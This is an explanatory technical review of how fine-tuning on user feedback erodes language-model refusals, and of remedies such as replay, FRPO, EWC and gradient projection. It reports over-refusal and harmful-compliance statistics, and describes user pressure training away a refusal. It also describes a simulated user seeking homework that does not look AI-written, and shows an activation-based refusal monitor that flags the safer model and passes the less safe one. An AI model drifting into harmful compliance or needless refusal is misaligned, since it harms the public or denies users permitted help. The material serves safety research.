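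Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, and it gave the first word of its refusal a probability of 95%. The user replies, "Stop lecturing me and answer." If the model would still refuse after reading this, the probability hardly changes, and neither do the weights. If the message would lower the probability to 60%, then A_i is −0.46, and training on this one user's pressure makes the refusal less likely for everyone. The update also affects the opening words of the reply, where much of a model's safety training seems to act.

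This is consistent with the paper's theoretical argument that, under idealized assumptions, SDPO raises the reward of whichever user is talking to the model, hostile or not. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest several remedies, including one they did not test, which is to add principles to the hindsight prompt for how the model should interpret feedback.

### Combining a score with a hint

Many useful reactions contain no instructions. For example, "Thanks, looks good" shows that a reply succeeded but contains no correction for the model to learn from. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines reinforcement learning with self-distillation. A separate judge model uses the user's reaction to rate each reply as good, bad or neutral several times, and these votes determine the reward. If the reaction contains a real correction, the judge also condenses it into a short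 hint, which is used to guide the model token by token. The training loss adds the two signals.

Hints can make training unstable if they shift the model's probabilities too far. The researchers choose the hint with the most overlap between the tokens the model favours with and without it. They also cap the log-probability difference for each token. With their cap of 1 for personal assistants, the comma in the water example would count as −1 instead of −2.48.

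In simulations, three users with different tastes shared one model with 4 billion weights. The combined method satisfied their preferences after an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for the reward alone and 29.7 for hints alone. One simulated user was a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written. The system learned this preference along with the others. A developer might not want to help with it, so the example illustrates the warning about SDPO.

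The main experiments with OpenClaw-RL did not measure refusals or the loss of older skills. But because the judge is separate, the developer could intervene there, for instance by having it reject complaints about correct refusals before they produce a hint or a low score. How well that worked would depend on the judge's accuracy in identifying correct refusals.

### Whether staying close to the original model preserves safety

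If low KL divergence protects old skills, it might also protect refusals. *RL's Razor* offers no direct evidence of this, because none of its benchmarks tests refusals. *Retaining by Doing* includes two sets of safety prompts but averages their results with those of the other tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to follow instructions through GRPO, its average score on five tests fell by 3.4 points. It could have lost 3.4 points on every test, or 17 points on one safety test and none on the rest.

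In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave extra safety training to Mistral and to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. The further a model moved from its safety-trained version in KL divergence, the lower its safety score fell. The score fell less in larger models. Helpfulness also declined, and nearly collapsed once the divergence reached about 0.3 per token.

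Low KL therefore tends to preserve safety, but two models that move equally far can end up with quite different safety scores. Sabbaghi and colleagues showed this with a new method of safety training, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of the current model. FRPO maximizes the lowest average reward that any model within a certain KL distance could have, as a precaution against later fine-tuning. This works out to replacing the average of the reward r with

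robust score = −λ log( average of exp(−r/λ) )

A smaller λ gives bad replies more influence on the robust score. Suppose one model's replies all earn a safety reward of 0.8, while another's earn 1.0 nine times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise. The second model has the higher average, 0.92. But with λ at 0.2, the value the researchers used for safety, its robust score is only 0.63, while the first model's is still 0.8. Occasional bad replies count heavily because a small change to the model could make them common.

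Before any further fine-tuning, models trained with FRPO and with GRPO did equally well on safety tests. Sabbaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions of Mistral under 48 settings that varied the data, learning rate and use of adapters. At similar KL divergences, the FRPO version kept the higher safety score. It also learned school mathematics about as well, scoring 56.2 after training on that task, compared with 55.5 for the GRPO version. When the researchers trained models on competition mathematics and then on code, accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.0% to 64.5% with FRPO and to 42.3% with GRPO.

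A KL limit on updates that was safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another. FRPO limits only the average divergence over prompts, so a model can stay within the limit and still change a lot on a few harmful requests.

Reinforcement learning did not remove the problem either. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make their safety-trained models more helpful, safety declined, and it declined more in the models whose earlier training had put less weight on bad replies. On-policy training reduces accidental damage to behaviour that the reward does not directly affect, but rewards from users usually do affect refusal, because users rarely reward it.

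## Replaying old examples during adaptation

If users rarely reward refusals, a developer can add refusals back into the training data. Replay mixes earlier examples, stored or regenerated, into each new update so that the model keeps training on behaviour it should retain. The developer has to decide which examples to keep, what share of the training they should make up, and what the model should learn from them. The last decision can determine whether the model becomes too willing to help with harmful requests or too quick to refuse harmless ones.

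### What to store and what to train on

Reservoir sampling is a simple way to fill a fixed-size buffer from a stream of conversations. If the buffer holds 500, the first 500 conversations all go in. After that, the nth conversation is added with probability 500/n and replaces a randomly chosen old one. Every conversation so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the developer needs no task labels. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, chose it because it works when tasks have no clear boundaries. Its drawback for safety is that the buffer has roughly the same proportions as the traffic. If 1% of conversations contain a harmful request, a buffer of 500 will hold about five of them, so a developer who wants replay to preserve the model's refusals has to pick those examples deliberately.

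Each stored example has a prompt and a reply. Experience replay (ER) trains the model to reproduce the stored reply, just as SFT does. Dark experience replay (DER), which Buzzega and colleagues introduced, instead trains the model to reproduce an earlier version's logits, the raw scores it gave to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. DER++ does both. One formula covers all three:

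loss = CE(new task) + β × CE(stored replies) + α × MSE(current logits, stored logits)

CE is cross-entropy, the SFT loss averaged over tokens, and MSE is the mean squared difference. ER sets α to 0, DER sets β to 0, and DER++ uses positive values for both. Setting both to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

Logits carry more information than a reply because they also include the model's scores for the tokens it did not choose. But saving every logit in two bytes for 500 replies of 200 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 32,000, takes 6.4 gigabytes. A developer who still has the old model can recompute them instead.

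### Three tasks in six orders

Buzzega and colleagues tested their methods on image classifiers. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) applied them to language models and measured the two replay signals separately. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained LoRA adapters for instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: generating code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and training made three passes over them.

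They first ran all six orders with no protection. The table shows how often the final model complied with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Order of training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, questions | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
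| Summaries, questions, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Questions, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Average of the six orders | 68.7% | 33.5% |

Harmful compliance rose in every task order, but by very different amounts, and it ended highest when the science questions came last. Training Llama on the science questions first raised its rate by less than 5 points, to 10.4%, while training on them last raised it by 13 or 22 points, depending on the order of the first two tasks. A developer who tests a new dataset on the original model could therefore badly underestimate its effect on a model that has already been updated on other data.

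A later task can also undo some of the harm. In one task order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after it trained on code, the last task. Training on a single task can also cause harm. Three batches of code alone raised the rate by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama, with a third as much data.

Order mattered much less in another experiment. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B on medicine, law and code in all six orders. The model's safety score started at 91.4 out of 100 and ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in every order. However, the score averages refusals with tests of truthfulness and bias, which may hide differences in refusal, and the tasks differed from those in the earlier experiment. Assuming that order never matters would be unwise, particularly for a developer whose users determine which tasks come next.

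### Training on safe answers or on the original model's outputs

For the replay comparison, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed a fixed buffer of 500 examples into the 5,000 for each task. The buffer held 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts paired with helpful answers, all from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. The comparison varied only the loss, by setting α and β to 0 or 1.

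The next table gives averages over three of the six orders, so its unprotected figures differ slightly from those above. The over-refusal rates come from 500 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in the OR-Bench-Hard test.

| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
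| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| ER (safe answers) | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| DER (original outputs) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| DER++ (both) | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on safe answers nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful compliance, but the model then refused two thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Matching the original outputs avoided most of the damage from the new tasks and kept both rates close to their original levels. Mistral therefore still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the hard harmless prompts, a fault that unprotected training had largely removed.

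The difference comes from the two losses. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the model towards refusal on a hypothetical replayed harmful request that the original model refuses 48% of the time. The example reduces the reply to a single choice between refusing and complying, and measures the push as the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the logits for those two choices.

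| Current chance of refusing | Push from a safe answer | Push from the original output |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| 48% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −6.05 |

If new training has lowered the chance of refusal to 31%, both losses raise it again. Training on the original output stops raising it at 48%, where the model matches that output exactly, while training on the safe answer keeps raising it until refusal is almost certain. If some other influence raises the chance to 95%, DER lowers it back toward 48%, because its loss measures only distance from the old model and therefore penalizes improvement in the same way as damage.

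The original model's faults were less visible in the real buffer than in this example, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful prompts that the model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. DER therefore never trained Mistral to comply with a harmful request. Mistral still did so on HarmBench because DER kept it close to the original model in general, and the original model complied with about half of such requests. ER changed the model even on prompts it had handled correctly, probably because the refusals in WildJailbreak were worded differently from Mistral's own, so it could still learn from them. That would also help explain the over-refusal, since training on refusal text can make a model refuse more often whatever the prompt.

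ER appears to have made Mistral better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more likely to refuse both. Under the threshold account given earlier, if Mistral had only lowered its threshold until harmful compliance reached 1.0%, over-refusal would have risen to about 89%. With ER, it rose to 66.4%. The comparison is rough, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different tests.

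Llama's over-refusal had little room to rise on the hard prompts, so the increase is clearer on easier harmless ones. On XSTest, a set of 250 such prompts, it rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with ER and to 10.5% with DER++, and did not rise with DER. Combining the two signals in DER++ thus avoided more than two thirds of the increase seen with ER while keeping nearly all the benefit. The combination helped Mistral less. Compared with ER, over-refusal on the hard prompts was 6 points lower, but harmful compliance was 6 points higher. Equal coefficients don't give the two signals equal influence, because the squared error is averaged over tens of thousands of vocabulary entries, most of them irrelevant to the reply. A developer could look for a better balance by varying α and β, which this study did not do.

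Across all six task orders, DER++ reduced Mistral's harmful compliance to 6.2–8.8% and Llama's to 0.8–2.1%, so replay also removed most of the effect of task order.

A more balanced buffer reduced over-refusal but increased harmful compliance. On two of the orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral using DER++ with a buffer of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts instead of 350 and 150. In one order, over-refusal on the hard prompts fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, and harmful compliance rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. These are only two runs, but the second looks like a good trade-off for a general assistant.

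The task scores did not reflect any of these differences, even though one model refused 3.9% of the hard harmless prompts and another refused 66.4%. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, and its scores for summaries and questions also stayed well above the original model's. Replaying safety examples even slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks.

The main contrast also appeared when the researchers repeated one order with three random seeds and when they tested a single order on Gemma-2-9B. But all the models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, automated judges scored every reply, and the harmful requests were fixed prompts rather than attacks tailored to the model.

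### An intact refusal direction does not guarantee safety

Since safety tests are slow and incomplete, a developer might hope to check refusal by looking inside the model. One candidate for this check is the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal activity at one layer on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts. Earlier work found that removing this direction from a model's activity nearly eliminated refusals.

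Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared each trained model's direction with the original's. A similarity of 1 means that the direction has not turned at all.

| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: harmful compliance | Llama: similarity | Llama: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| ER | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
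| DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

In Mistral, the direction turned by almost the same amount with ER as without protection, but the unprotected model complied with most harmful requests and the ER model with hardly any. DER barely changed the direction, and the model stayed about as willing to help with harmful requests as the original, complying with nearly half of them. A monitor based on this measurement would have flagged the ER model, which had the lowest harmful compliance, and passed the DER model.

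Refusal can also largely stop depending on the direction. When the researchers removed each Llama model's own direction, refusals of harmful prompts fell by 71% in the DER model but by only 6% in the ER model. Refusal in the ER model must depend mostly on something else, perhaps a different direction or a different layer. The test used 60 prompts and one layer per model, so it can't show which of these is right.

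### Starting from a safer model

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, had reported much better results with DER. They safety-trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half harmful and half harmless. They then trained it on one further task, replaying 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 task examples. When the task was school mathematics, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% after DER. Its accuracy in mathematics was 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.0% with DER.

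The results look consistent once we consider the starting models. Alssum and colleagues used DER to match the outputs of a model fresh from safety training, so it preserved safe behavior. Mistral was far from safe to begin with, and DER preserved its unsafe behavior. Alssum and colleagues' model also had only one further task to learn, rather than three. The studies suggest that a developer should repair the starting model and test it for both harmful compliance and over-refusal before using its outputs as the target for later updates.

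Alssum and colleagues also replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful requests and harmful answers, which makes their test more like unfiltered traffic. They compared DER with learning without forgetting (LwF), which keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to the old model's without storing old examples. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

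| Harmful share of the new data | Ordinary training | DER | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 4.8% | 59.9% |

LwF still worked when 10% of the data was harmful but failed abruptly at higher proportions, while DER worsened slowly. A-GEM uses stored safety examples only to remove the part of each update that conflicts with them. On clean mathematics data its rate was 0.9%, about the same as DER's, but it rose to 16.6% when 10% of the data was harmful.

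DER had a drawback here too, because it made the models refuse more harmless prompts. With 10% harmful data, models trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts, depending on the task, compared with about 1% after ordinary training and at most 3.0% with LwF. The low rate after ordinary training is not much of an advantage, since those models also complied with more than three quarters of harmful prompts.

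### How much to replay, and when

In the two-task example, at least half the batch had to be refusals to hold refusal steady. Real models need a far smaller share. When Alssum and colleagues cut their buffer from 250 examples to 50, about 1% of the task data, the harmful-compliance rate with DER rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. The example did not account for the refusal gradient growing as refusal weakens, and real gradients may also conflict less than the invented ones.

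More replay is not always safer. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a small amount of safety data made models less harmful without hurting their general abilities, while too much made them refuse harmless requests. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) found that more safety data could also increase harmful compliance. Llama-3-8B, trained on school mathematics, complied with 0.86% of one set of jailbreak prompts when safety examples made up 10% of the training data, and 8.07% when they made up 30%. Fang, Zhou and Chen suggest that the extra data adds noise. Another possibility is that they tried to include equal numbers of easy and difficult safety examples but ran short of difficult ones.

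The quality of the replayed examples matters more than their number. Fang and colleagues made BeaverTails, a public collection of safety conversations, a tenth of the training data. Averaged over five tasks, Llama-3's rate of harmful replies rose from 6.28% without replay to 31.60% with it. Guo and colleagues also mixed 10% BeaverTails into each of their three tasks, and there it raised the final safety score from 43.6 to 64.8, still well below the initial 91.4. Alssum and colleagues took the harmful examples for their poisoning experiments from a dangerous subset of the same collection. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the answers before using a public safety dataset for replay.

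Replaying a fixed share of old examples also gives stable skills as much replay as declining ones. Guo and colleagues tested refusals on 200 harmful prompts after each task and added a brief round of safety replay only if the refusal rate had dropped more than 5% below its original level. Their other protections, which restrict how the weights can change, had already produced a safety score of 83.7, and the replay added 1.5 points.

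In *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026) adjust the mix during training. Every 50 steps, a small controller sets each earlier task's share of the next batches, based on the loss on that task and whether it is rising. Training such a controller takes many complete runs, so they trained it on small models and then used it unchanged on Llama-3-8B. This can work because small and large models tend to forget the same tasks, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.90, though the agreement was weaker for medicine and law. Compared with the best alternative that did not learn its policy on the large model, the controller reduced forgetting by 3.5 points and raised the safety score by 5.8. That score penalizes over-refusal, so refusing everything could not have produced the gain. The controller needs a separate test set for each earlier task, which a developer with unlabelled traffic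 would have to build.

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules replay by how far the weights have moved rather than by the number of training steps, since the same number of steps can change a model a little or a lot. The paper acknowledges that movement is only an indirect sign of forgetting. A direct test of refusal is a better trigger for replay when the developer has the resources to run one.

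For ordinary skills, choosing examples well can partly make up for replaying fewer of them. *SuRe* (2025) favours examples to which the model had given a low probability. With a buffer of 300 and one replayed example for every two new ones, this gave a final accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 73.4% for random selection. With one replayed example for every 16 new ones, both accuracies were lower but the advantage was larger, at 68.4% compared with 66.6%.

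Replay sometimes helps new learning instead of slowing it down. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), mixing general web text into the training data improved performance on the new task. The gain was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much task data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. The best share of web text was lower for code, which was rare in that text.

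### When the old data are missing

Many developers build on a model that another company trained, without access to its original training data or safety examples. They can instead replay examples that the model writes itself. In 2024, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* did this by showing the model a few sample tasks and asking for more like them.

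In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) generated replay data without using any samples of the original training data. They prompted the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B with only the start-of-text marker, and it generated passages that resembled its original training data. They then trained the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with a KL penalty that kept its predictions on these passages close to the original model's. This almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on public text written by others. However, training the model to reproduce that public text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model then had another new body of text to learn. When replay data is unfamiliar, matching the original model's predictions is therefore safer than training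 the model to reproduce the text.

The first three passages the model produced were a report of a medical trial, a retelling of Cinderella and a piece of Python code. None contains a user request or a refusal. Marek and colleagues tested knowledge, not safety, and there is little reason to expect such text to protect refusals. *Replay on Demand* (2026) makes the point that replay protects only what the pool of examples represents. For Qwen models, the paper used a public corpus because the original training data was unavailable. This still reduced forgetting substantially, but the loss on the substitute text was a less reliable guide to how much the model had forgotten.

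Replay also cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on so much English text that it had no spare capacity, then taught it Spanish. A strong penalty preserved its English but kept it from learning Spanish well. A model of the same size with less earlier training could learn Spanish and keep its English.

Fang and colleagues prompted the model to write requests on safety topics and answer them, then filtered out duplicate and irrelevant examples. They used a separate safety classifier to detect unsafe answers. How they handled those answers greatly affected how often the adapted model gave harmful replies. The rates below are for Llama-3, averaged over five tasks.

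| Replay data | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| Generated examples, unfiltered | 5.91% |
| Filtered, unsafe answers removed | 4.99% |
| Filtered, unsafe answers rewritten as safe ones | 0.58% |

Unfiltered examples did little because the model was imitating its own answers, including the faulty ones, much as in DER. Removing the unsafe answers left only cases that the model already handled well. Rewriting the unsafe answers taught the model something new about the requests it got wrong, and made most of the models safer than they were before fine-tuning. The researchers could compare the method with real safety data only on OLMo2, where 0.50% of replies were harmful with generated examples and 0.60% with the original data.

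If a classifier is too strict, the rewritten answers will teach the model to refuse borderline requests, where over-refusal does the most harm. For example, the researchers treat a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel as harmful and count Llama-3's offer to help as a failure, but many developers would want the model to help. The study's two measures, harmful replies and task accuracy, would not reveal over-refusal.

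Developers who have the original training data can mix it with new examples written by the unmodified model. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), the team that adapted the open model Nemotron 3 Super did this with part of its published post-training data, and the mix let them target skills such as chat and reasoning.

### Stale examples and private ones

A replay buffer preserves old answers even when they are no longer right. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 monthly collections of web pages in order, from 2013 to 2024. Replay was essential for remembering the older pages in general. It also helped with stable subjects such as mathematics, but it reduced performance on fast-changing ones, including questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and the documentation of PyTorch, a software library.

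The share given to old data matters more as the history gets longer. If every month gets an equal share, the newest makes up half of the training data in month two but only 1% in month 100. Li and colleagues found that, over many months, equal shares held back the learning of new material too much, and that reserving half of each update for the current month worked better.

Safety examples also become outdated. A company may decide to answer medical questions that it used to refuse, and replaying the old refusals will then train the model against the new policy. Saved logits are harder to correct than saved replies, because a person can read and rewrite a reply but not 32,000 scores per token. Buzzega and colleagues raised a related concern that logits saved just before a sudden shift in the data could be badly biased, and they added the correct labels in DER++ to counteract this. When a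 developer changes a policy, the practical course is to rewrite the affected replies and discard their logits.

Replay also poses a privacy risk. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) examined whether models forget individual records as training continues, which could help protect the people in them. It found that the speed of forgetting depends on when an example appears and whether it is duplicated. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment trained the model on each task example three times and on each buffer example nine times, with replay continuing until the end of training. If those examples had been users' conversations, any protection from forgetting would have been weakest for the people whose messages were in the buffer.

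A developer that keeps the records must also be able to delete them. Li and colleagues point out that replay becomes more expensive if the developer has to remove old data when they expire. Deleting a conversation from the buffer stops further training on it but does not undo its effect on the weights. Using generated examples avoids storing the original records, but these examples can still contain private text that the model has memorized. For refusals, the developer can avoid most of the problem by using harmful prompts written by staff or taken from a checked public dataset, which contain no users' private information. Such prompts won't cover every new trick hostile users invent, so the developer still needs to learn from the traffic, for example by having staff write new prompts that use the same tricks.

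## Limiting how an update may change the weights

Replay preserves old behaviour by continuing to train the model on examples of it. A developer can also limit how the weights change during training on new data, either by penalizing changes to weights that earlier skills depend on or by altering the direction of each training step. These methods still need examples of the behaviour to protect, but a few hundred may be enough.

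### A spring on every weight

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Suppose a network has learned task A and its weights are now θ*. It then trains on task B with

loss = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The sum runs over all the weights. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, where F_i sets the stiffness for that weight and λ sets the overall importance of the old task. If task B pulls on a weight with a constant gradient g, the weight settles g/(λF_i) away from its old value. Under the same gradient, a weight with a hundredth of the F_i therefore moves a hundred times as far.

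F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, the developer takes an input from task A, draws an answer from the model's predictions, squares the derivative of that answer's log-probability with respect to weight i, and averages the result over many inputs and answers. If F_i is large, a small change in weight i changes the model's predictions a lot. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher matrix also approximates the curvature of the loss. With λ at 1, the EWC penalty is then Störk's formula for forgetting, ½ΔᵀHΔ, without the interactions between weights.

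Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. When a penalty pulled every weight equally strongly toward its old value, the network forgot less of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which pulls harder on the weights that matter more to earlier tasks, it learned the second task and still remembered the first. They also trained a network on ten Atari games, with a maximum score of one point per game for reaching human level. Its total stayed below 1 with ordinary training. With EWC it learned several games, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have.

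### Where the importance estimates go wrong

Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked their estimates of which weights were important by adding noise to a trained network's weights. As expected, noise that mostly spared the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly. But noise added only in directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher matrix, did just as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. They concluded that the method underestimates how much some weights matter.

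EWC's penalty is also inaccurate because it ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the refusal loss equals half the square of the change in the sum of two weights. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases it by 2. EWC's penalty is 1 in both cases.

For refusals, the most worrying error is underestimating the importance of weights behind behaviour that the model already performs confidently. Many implementations calculate importance from the recorded answer instead of one drawn from the model, which gives the empirical Fisher. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that the resulting scores almost vanish when the model gives the right answer with high confidence. The table covers a single choice between refusing and complying, where refusal is the recorded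 answer. It shows how much this example adds to the importance of a weight that shifts the difference between the two logits one for one.

| Chance of refusing | Recorded answer | Answer drawn from the model | Liu and Chang's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

A low importance score is correct for tiny weight changes, since they barely affect a very confident refusal. But later training can move the weights far enough to undo the refusal, and with a low score, the EWC penalty does almost nothing to prevent this. Liu and Chang's correction reverses the sign of the logits while calculating importance, so confident answers count most. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) divides out the size of each example's output gradient, so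 all examples count about equally except those whose gradient is almost zero. This raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC on one image benchmark.

Wiest also found that corrupted examples with a high loss dominate the empirical Fisher. A developer who estimates importance from unfiltered conversations could therefore protect the weights responsible for wrong or harmful recorded answers, while the model's reliable refusals add almost nothing to the estimate. Using a small, checked set of refusals and helpful answers would be better.

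The way F is calculated also affects how well EWC works. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five ways of calculating F on a sequence of image tasks. Accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% without EWC. On an easier benchmark the best accuracies hardly differed, but a popular shortcut that squares the gradient of a whole batch needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. Copying λ from a paper that calculated F differently could therefore leave a model almost unprotected. Van de Ven recommends calculating F exactly on fewer examples. For a language model, that would take one gradient for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so it is more practical to estimate F from answers sampled from the model.

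In these image experiments, the network also received a label for the task it was doing. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tests only this setting because earlier work found that EWC performs poorly when the domain or the set of classes changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty for two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Huszár questioned whether it suits longer sequences. Live traffic is a long sequence without task labels, so EWC's early successes are weak evidence that it would work there.

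### Turning the update away from old tasks

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, a method that stores examples of each old task and calculates their gradients before every training step. It then replaces the new task's gradient with the closest vector whose dot product with every old gradient is zero or positive. A small gradient-descent step using this vector should not raise the loss on any old task's stored examples.

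With one old task, B, the method changes nothing unless the two gradients conflict. If they do, it subtracts the conflicting part:

new gradient = g_A − (g_A · g_B / g_B · g_B) g_B

In the two-task example, the coding gradient is (1, 0) and the refusal gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is −0.5 and the refusal gradient's squared length is 0.5, so the fraction is −1 and the projected gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The projected gradient's dot product with the refusal gradient is zero, so the step leaves the refusal loss unchanged to first order. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step lowers the coding loss by 0.05 instead of 0.1.

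A batch that was half refusals also held refusal steady, but its gradient, (0.25, 0.25), was only half as long as the projected one, so coding improved half as fast. Projection amounts to finding the break-even mixture at every step, so the developer doesn't have to choose a share of refusals. It also works better when the model already refuses well. A smaller refusal gradient raises the break-even share but leaves the projected gradient at (0.5, 0.5), because only the direction of the refusal gradient matters. However, when that gradient is small, a few stored examples may give a poor estimate of its direction.

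PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), is for tasks trained together. When two gradients conflict, it projects each one to remove the part that opposes the other, then adds the results. Here the coding gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5), the refusal gradient becomes (0, 0.5), and their sum is (0.5, 1). One step lowers the coding loss by 0.05 and the refusal loss by 0.025. Adding the original gradients would have given the same progress on coding and none on refusal. With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order of the projections, and PCGrad works best with a random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) suggests this may mean that removing the conflicting part isn't always right. It also notes that the proof that PCGrad converges covers only two tasks with convex losses, and the losses of neural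 networks are not convex.

Orthogonal projection is stricter than either method because it removes every part of the update that lies along a protected direction, even a part that would help. If the refusal gradient were (0.5, 0.5), coding practice would improve refusal. GEM and PCGrad would then leave the coding gradient unchanged, and refusal would improve by 0.05 per step. Orthogonal projection would change the coding gradient to (0.5, −0.5), which halves the progress on coding and eliminates the improvement in refusal.

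### Does removing conflict improve the result?

The case for these methods depends on the assumption that training with less gradient conflict gives a model a better balance of skills. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) tested this assumption in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* They used miniature versions, with 3.2 to 6.7 million weights, of multimodal models that both interpret and generate images. The models learned to answer questions about a five-by-five grid of colours and to produce such grids from descriptions.

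Researchers trained 63 versions of a model with different data mixtures, random seeds and ways of combining gradients, including PCGrad. Gradient conflict early in training was a poor predictor of a model's final score, the average of its accuracy on the two tasks (rank correlation −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.08). The worst method never learned to generate grids, yet its gradients looked about as compatible as those from ordinary training. Final training loss was a far better predictor; its correlation with the final score was −0.93.

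Jiang and colleagues then used projection to remove increasing amounts of conflict while keeping everything else fixed. Removing all of it changed the final score by −0.002, much less than the spread of 0.037 between random seeds. But there was almost no conflict to begin with. It measured 0.005 on a scale where direct opposition would score 1, compared with a coefficient of 0.71 for coding and refusal in the two-task example.

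The audit therefore shows fairly well that a low conflict score doesn't guarantee a healthy model, but it is weak evidence about how much removing strong conflict helps. This is because its models learned both tasks together from scratch, whereas a deployment update can damage refusals that the model learned earlier and is no longer trained on. With 63 versions, the study could also have missed a moderate correlation.

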